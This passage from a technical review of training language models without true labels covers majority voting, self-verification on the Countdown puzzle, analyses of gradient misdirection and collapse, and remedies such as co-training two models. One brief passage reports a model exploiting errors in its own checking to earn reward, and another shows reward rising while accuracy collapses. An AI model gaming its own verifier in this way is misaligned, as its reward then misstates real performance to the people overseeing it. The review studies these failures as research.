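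He and colleagues also list the measure as needing no correct answers. Although the training doesn't use them, the measure as defined does, because checking whether a reward is correct requires the true answer. A user without answers would need a substitute, such as the training step at which the model begins to give the same answer to different problems.

### When the model checks its own solutions

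He and colleagues contrast these rewards with external ones, which come from something outside the model's probabilities, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. Their test case is Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. A proposed solution is easy to check even when finding one is hard.

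He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles with three different rewards. In the self-verification run, the model wrote an expression and then received a checklist asking whether the expression was valid, used each number exactly once, and equaled the target. Its true-or-false answer appears to have been the reward. They call this verdict the "proxy reward used during training". They also mention a program that computed the correct scores, but don't state its role clearly. It most likely supplied the reward in the comparison run with correct answers and measured accuracy in all three runs.

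If so, the reward was less external than the name suggests, because the same language model wrote the solution and judged it. It differed from a confidence reward in that the model was asked to check specific facts.

Both models became much more accurate with self-verification than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. The share of correct verdicts fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit errors in its own checking, but then recovered and stayed above one half. True accuracy rose throughout. The comparison did not include majority voting, which had lasted longer than the entropy rewards on DAPO.

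The quality of the checking mattered a lot. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with one detailed checklist but not with a shorter one. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60 percent to more than 80 percent. Countdown is a favorable case, because even a small model can verify a line of arithmetic. Checking a long proof or a policy argument may be nearly as hard as writing one, and a model that makes a mistake in its solution may repeat it when checking.

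## Shared errors, independent errors and the remedies tried in language models

Training with a majority-vote reward can leave a model with wrong answers to every problem it trained on and still make it better at others. With more problems, the same reward can ruin the model. Whether the mistakes have something in common matters more than the share of wrong labels, which does not explain this difference. Mistakes can be shared in two ways. Many problems may push the model in the same wrong direction, for example toward shorter answers, or several models or wordings of one question may produce the same wrong answer. Two papers from October 2026 examine mistakes shared across problems, while most of the remedies target mistakes that are not shared across models or wordings.

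### Why unrelated mistakes cancel

At each training step, the model solves a batch of problems, and the changes that each problem calls for add up to one update of the weights. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the one that true labels would give for the same solutions:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_true + E

Here E is the part of the vote update at right angles to the true-label update. A positive β only makes the step smaller, much like a lower learning rate, whereas E turns the step in a wrong direction. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of G_true. For Qwen3-4B-Base, R was 0.43 before training, corresponding to an angle of 22 degrees between the vote update and the true-label update, and 0.24 after 20 steps, corresponding to 14 degrees. Wilson and colleagues could not explain why R was 0.62 at step 10.

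Batches help because unrelated errors partly cancel. A hundred errors of equal size in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one error, while a hundred errors in the same direction add up to a hundred times one. The correct signal does have a common direction, since learning to solve one problem also helps with others. If a share ε of the B problems in a batch has a wrong majority answer, then

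R² = ε · (s_e/s_g)² · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e)/(1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

where s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the correct signal on one problem. The alignments ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far these point the same way on different problems, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 40 percent of the majority answers are wrong, the two sizes are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value measured on problems with a correct majority. The misdirection is then:

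| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as the signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors, but no batch size brings the last column below 0.40. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment of the voting errors was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward.

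### Tests on five models

Wilson and colleagues measured agreement between updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two true-label updates from different problems had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each update is specific to its problems. After correcting for this noise, they found a cosine of about 1 between the expected vote update and the expected true-label update on all five Qwen and Llama models. The widest 95 percent interval extended down to 0.92.

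They then corrupted the true rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. One flipped rewards at random. The other flipped about the same share by a common rule, which took the reward from the longest correct solutions and gave one to the shortest incorrect solutions. The corrected cosines were:

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
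| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from estimation error. Random flips shorten the expected update but keep its direction. If each reward r flips with probability ε, its expected value is (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant ε, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε) · G_true. At a flip rate of 30 percent, the expected update is 40 percent as long. The length rule favors short solutions on every problem, so its errors add up.

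A wrong label also has little effect on its own problem. In a batch of 64 or more problems, each problem contributes less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the problems in the comparison had a wrong majority answer. By the researchers' estimate, the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. Training also corrected some votes on new problems. Among the hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these (20 percent) had a correct one after 20 steps, compared with about 7 percent from resampling alone.

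The comparison excludes problems on which all 16 solutions were correct or all were wrong, which left 164 of 256 problems in the main test. When every solution is wrong, true labels give no update, but a vote can still reinforce the most common mistake. With the excluded problems added back, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still consistent with 1, while the misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Votes therefore moved the model a good deal in ways that true labels would not have, but these movements had no clear common direction.

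Training on true labels also produced a more accurate model than training on votes. After 20 steps, accuracy on single answers to MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true labels. The most common of 64 answers was correct on 74.7 percent of problems before training, 77.2 percent after training with votes and 84.5 percent after training with true labels. Updates with similar directions at each step can evidently still produce different final models.

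One reason may be that errors at different steps are slightly related. Over nine successive steps, the average cosine between the voting errors of any two steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-label updates. The total error grew a little faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated.

### How a shared bias can take over

Ding studies what happens over many more updates, using a simplified model with N yes/no problems. The logit for problem i is

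zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone and v is common to all of them, like a general preference for "yes". A larger λ gives v more influence. Each step trains on a few problems drawn at random, and on average it changes the logit by

(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems)

Here η is the learning rate and F is the push from three votes, p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The problem's own part contains 1/N because the problem comes up in only some of the steps. The shared part does not shrink with N, because every problem in every batch changes v.

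If half of the problems lean toward "yes" and the other half lean equally toward "no", their pushes on v cancel, but a chance shift can upset this balance. Suppose the two groups give "yes" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and a small change in v raises these to 0.65 and 0.45. The "yes" group then pushes up by 0.068 and the "no" group pushes down by 0.025, so v moves further toward "yes". If the probabilities instead go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.92 and 0.12, the pushes are 0.062 up and 0.080 down, and the shift shrinks. Shifts stop growing and start to shrink once the favored answer's probability exceeds 0.79.

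The outcome depends on a race. Voting gradually makes each problem more confident, which takes it out of the unstable range, but this takes longer with more problems. The shared bias grows at a rate that does not depend on N. It wins if N exceeds a critical number of roughly

N_c = ln(1/δ)/(λ² · ln(F_max/F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, F₀ is the push at the starting confidence and F_max = 0.096 is the largest possible push. Replacing ln(1/δ) by 2.6 fits Ding's simulations well. With λ = 0.1, this gives:

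| Starting probability of the favored answer | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 190 |
| 0.62 | 490 |
| 0.70 | 1,900 |
| 0.79 or more | No collapse at any size |

In simulated runs above the critical number, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, because every problem ended with the same answer. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 only raised the critical number from 355 to 765. When all problems started above 0.79, none changed its answer, even with ten times as much training.

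#### Tests on a small network

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The model learned first from labeled examples and then from majority votes alone. Starting from 82 percent accuracy, it collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems but in all six with 512 or more.

A modified version of the network scored the digits as given, scored them again with the two halves swapped, and used the difference. This canceled any constant preference for "yes", leaving none to amplify. The modified network collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, it collapsed in 335 of 336. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

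The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. From measurements taken before the training on votes, it predicted collapse in 46 percent of runs on average, but 71 percent collapsed. One network that should have been almost completely safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Training can change how strongly problems affect one another, and measurements taken beforehand do not capture that change.

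#### Rewarding varied answers

Ding added a bonus for the entropy of the average answer in each batch, to keep the model from giving every problem the same answer. In the simplified model, a bonus weight of 0.5 or more prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, none of 24 runs with such a weight ended with one dominant answer, compared with seven of eight runs without the bonus. But accuracy on new inputs still fell to about 50 percent.

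The network had become confident in an arbitrary rule that gave the answer "yes" for about half of the inputs. Besides the general preference for "yes", its weights contain other shared directions, which raise some answers and lower others. These leave the overall balance unchanged, so the bonus does not restrain them, and one of them grew instead. Distribution alignment has the same weakness because it controls how often each answer appears but not which inputs receive it.

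### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two papers mostly describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps, less than a quarter of one pass through 29,000 problems. Ding's runs lasted 100 to 300 passes or more. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, a language model's accuracy on a large set of problems peaked only after 400 to 600 steps.

Ding's account is also compatible with finding no shared error at the start. When preferences are balanced, the average push on v is zero, so a single update would look normal even though a small shift would grow. Errors at successive steps are slightly aligned, which could be an early sign of such growth, but nine steps are too few to tell.

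The results on batch size are also consistent with each other. A larger batch cancels more of the random error in each update, which makes the initial chance shift smaller, but it does not slow the growth of a shift that already exists. This would explain why batch size strongly affects the direction of one update but only slightly affects the critical number of problems.

Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems because errors could accumulate if the model revisits the same ones, but in Ding's theory, a larger collection of problems gives the shared bias more time to grow. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training was stable on small sets and collapsed on large ones, which supports Ding's theory for long training. For a few dozen steps, fresh problems are probably safe.

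Ding's explanation of collapse in language models is plausible but unconfirmed. He did not test a pretrained language model, and math problems have many possible answers, so a common preference may start out much weaker than in a yes/no task. Repeating the measurements of Wilson and colleagues until a model collapses would test the explanation. If Ding is right, errors from successive steps should become more and more aligned.

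### Voting across rephrased questions

The simplest remedy is to take the label for a question from a different wording of it. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) has the model answer both the original question and a rephrased version several times. The majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. If the majority answer is 12 for the original and 15 for the rephrased version, training favors 15 on the original and 12 on the rephrased version. An answer that depends on one wording therefore does not reinforce itself. FixMatch applies the same principle to images, labeling one altered copy of an image and training on another.

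Another version takes the votes from a slowly changing teacher, as in Mean Teacher. A third combines the two. After training Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies in percent, where GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems:

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Model's own vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
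| Rephrased question | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three versions beat ordinary voting on the first three tests but not on the small AIME set. The high GSM8K scores are hard to interpret because the untrained model scored only 27.8 percent in this setup but 88.3 percent in a later paper's tests. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning the expected answer format.

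Comparing answers to rephrased questions cannot reveal an error that affects every wording. A model that treats every square number as even will make the same mistake in both versions. The comparison also fails to detect the worst form of collapse, in which the model answers 1 to everything, because its answers always match. A poor rephrasing can change the problem and introduce new errors. A slowly updated teacher delays the feedback but eventually reproduces the model's mistakes.

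How slowly the teacher should change is unclear. Wilson and colleagues tested the extreme case, taking labels from the original model and never updating them. After 20 steps, the majority label was correct on 33 percent of problems, compared with 35 percent for current votes. But the fixed labels produced only 63 percent of the useful movement toward the true-label update, while current votes produced 98 percent. Older labels may therefore provide the stability that Shafayat and colleagues saw with fixed votes, but slow learning.

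### Unlearning the dominant answer

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, test whether an answer remains popular after a deliberate attempt to suppress it. For each question, their method takes these steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions.
2. A temporary copy of the model takes one training step that makes those solutions less likely.
3. The copy writes another 16 solutions.
4. The answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two shares becomes the pseudo-label.

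The unlearning loss for each token is −ln(1 − p), which pushes the token's logit down by p. It therefore acts most strongly on confident predictions, whereas a hard pseudo-label pushes hardest on uncertain ones. If an answer has a share of a before unlearning and b afterward, its score is 2ab/(a + b). For example:

| Answer | Share before | Share after | Average share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
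| 12 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 0.17 |
| 15 | 25% | 30% | 27.5% | 0.27 |

Ordinary voting and a vote over all 32 solutions both pick 12. The harmonic mean is low whenever either share is low, so it picks 15.

Solutions that give the chosen answer earn a reward of 1. If the original majority answer is different, solutions that give it earn 0.5. The copy's solutions help choose the label, but they are used for training only when the model's recent answers agree more than half of the time. Consistency regularization is again the older counterpart, this time with a change to the network instead of the input.

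After training on about 14,000 DAPO problems, Du and colleagues measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

| Source of labels | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own vote | 27.8% | 46.4% | 50.2% |
| Rephrased question | 30.6% | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| Slow teacher | 29.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Dual Consensus | 31.4% | 47.4% | 50.9% |
| True answers | 31.5% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

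Dual Consensus did best on every model among the methods that don't use true answers, but its lead over ordinary voting was only 0.7 to 1.0 points on the Qwen models. Rephrasing and the slow teacher hardly helped Qwen3-8B in this comparison.

The new voting rule also seems to contribute little of the gain. On five of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 56.3 percent with Qwen3-8B. Replacing the harmonic mean with an ordinary majority vote lowered the average to 56.0 percent, removing the half reward lowered it to 55.4, and always training on the copy's solutions lowered it to 53.4. These solutions can therefore do harm if they enter training too early.

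The method assumes that correct answers survive unlearning better than wrong ones. The unlearning loss doesn't ensure this, because it suppresses confident tokens in correct and incorrect solutions alike. If the model reaches the same wrong answer by several routes, suppressing one may leave the others. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the model and its copy can then give the same wrong answer and reinforce it.

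### Models that label for one another

A separate model is less likely to repeat a model's mistake than an altered copy of that model or the same model answering a rephrased question. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) has two models that share no weights answer the same questions, and trains both, using the majority answer of each as the pseudo-label for the other. This is a form of co-training, an idea from 1998 in which two classifiers with different views of the data teach each other.

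Earlier experiments show why separate weights may matter. In the tests reported in Debiased Self-Training, two heads that shared a feature extractor and generated pseudo-labels for each other hardly improved on FixMatch.

Yang and colleagues analyze a single question by grouping all wrong answers into one. Let a and b be the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. A model trained on its own votes ends up correct if its probability starts above 0.5. When two models train each other at the same learning rate, both end up correct if a + b is above 1, and both end up wrong if it is below 1:

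| Starting probabilities | Each trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | One correct, one wrong | Both correct |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | One correct, one wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

The theorem shows that Co-RL leads both models to the correct answer from more starting points, but by symmetry it also leads both to the wrong answer from more starting points. When the models disagree, the one whose probability is farther from 0.5 decides the outcome. If all starting pairs were equally likely, average accuracy would be 50 percent with either kind of training. Co-RL therefore helps only if the more confident model is usually right when the two disagree.

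In the experiments, that condition seems to have held often enough. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models of similar size on math problems, giving one model of each pair rephrased questions. The average accuracies over seven tests of math, programming and science were:

| Source of labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.1% | 38.7% | 50.4% | 44.7% |
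| Model's own vote | 47.3% | 43.1% | 54.9% | 46.1% |
| Slow teacher | 45.6% | 41.8% | 55.8% | 46.6% |
| Co-RL | 49.3% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 47.7% |
| True answers | 47.4% | 43.0% | 57.9% | 47.1% |

Co-RL had a higher average score than training on true answers, but this does not mean that its labels were better. For Qwen2.5-7B, true answers gave better results on five of the seven tests, including all three math tests, and Co-RL on the other two. Co-RL's higher average comes mainly from the science questions in GPQA, where it scored 31.3 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for training on true answers.

 

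Training two models also takes twice as much compute as training one, so Yang and colleagues compared Co-RL with pairs in which each model was trained separately on its own votes and the two then voted together on test questions. Pairs trained with Co-RL were still 2.0 to 3.1 points more accurate. Much of the benefit may come from avoiding collapse. At the end of one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B trained with Co-RL were each about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 than the same models trained on their own votes, which had deteriorated.

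The partner can be a weaker model. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4 percent when it trained together with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 55.8 percent when the 3B model only supplied labels. With Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from a different family, it reached 58.2 percent.

### Mistakes that the models share

Two models can correct each other only where their answers differ. Before any training, Yang and colleagues had pairs of models answer 500 MATH problems once each:

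| Qwen2.5-7B paired with | Exactly one correct | Both wrong | Both wrong with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, sampled again | 19.0% | 25.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |

When both answers were wrong, they matched about 20 percent of the time for the model paired with itself, but only 6 percent for the pair from different families. Pairing models from different families therefore removes many shared mistakes, but not all. Where the models still make the same mistake, each rewards the other for the wrong answer, and their agreement looks the same as agreement on a correct one.

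These figures may understate the problem on other tasks. Two wrong answers to an open-ended math problem rarely match by chance, but on a four-choice question, two models that pick wrong answers at random will match a third of the time. Models that learned from similar text may also share misconceptions. Training them to agree can increase the overlap further, and the reward doesn't prevent both from eventually giving the same single answer to every question.

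*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) avoids voting by having a model create practice problems whose answers it chooses in advance. Given a question about an image, the model writes a similar question and its answer, then creates a matching image. Across 17 benchmarks, the best version improved BAGEL-7B, a model that can both read and create images, by 7.2 percent relative to its original scores, compared with 0.6 percent for training on majority votes. A wrong answer to the original question no longer becomes a label, but the same model checks whether each new image fits its answer. If it miscounts objects both when creating an image and when checking it, the wrong label still enters training.
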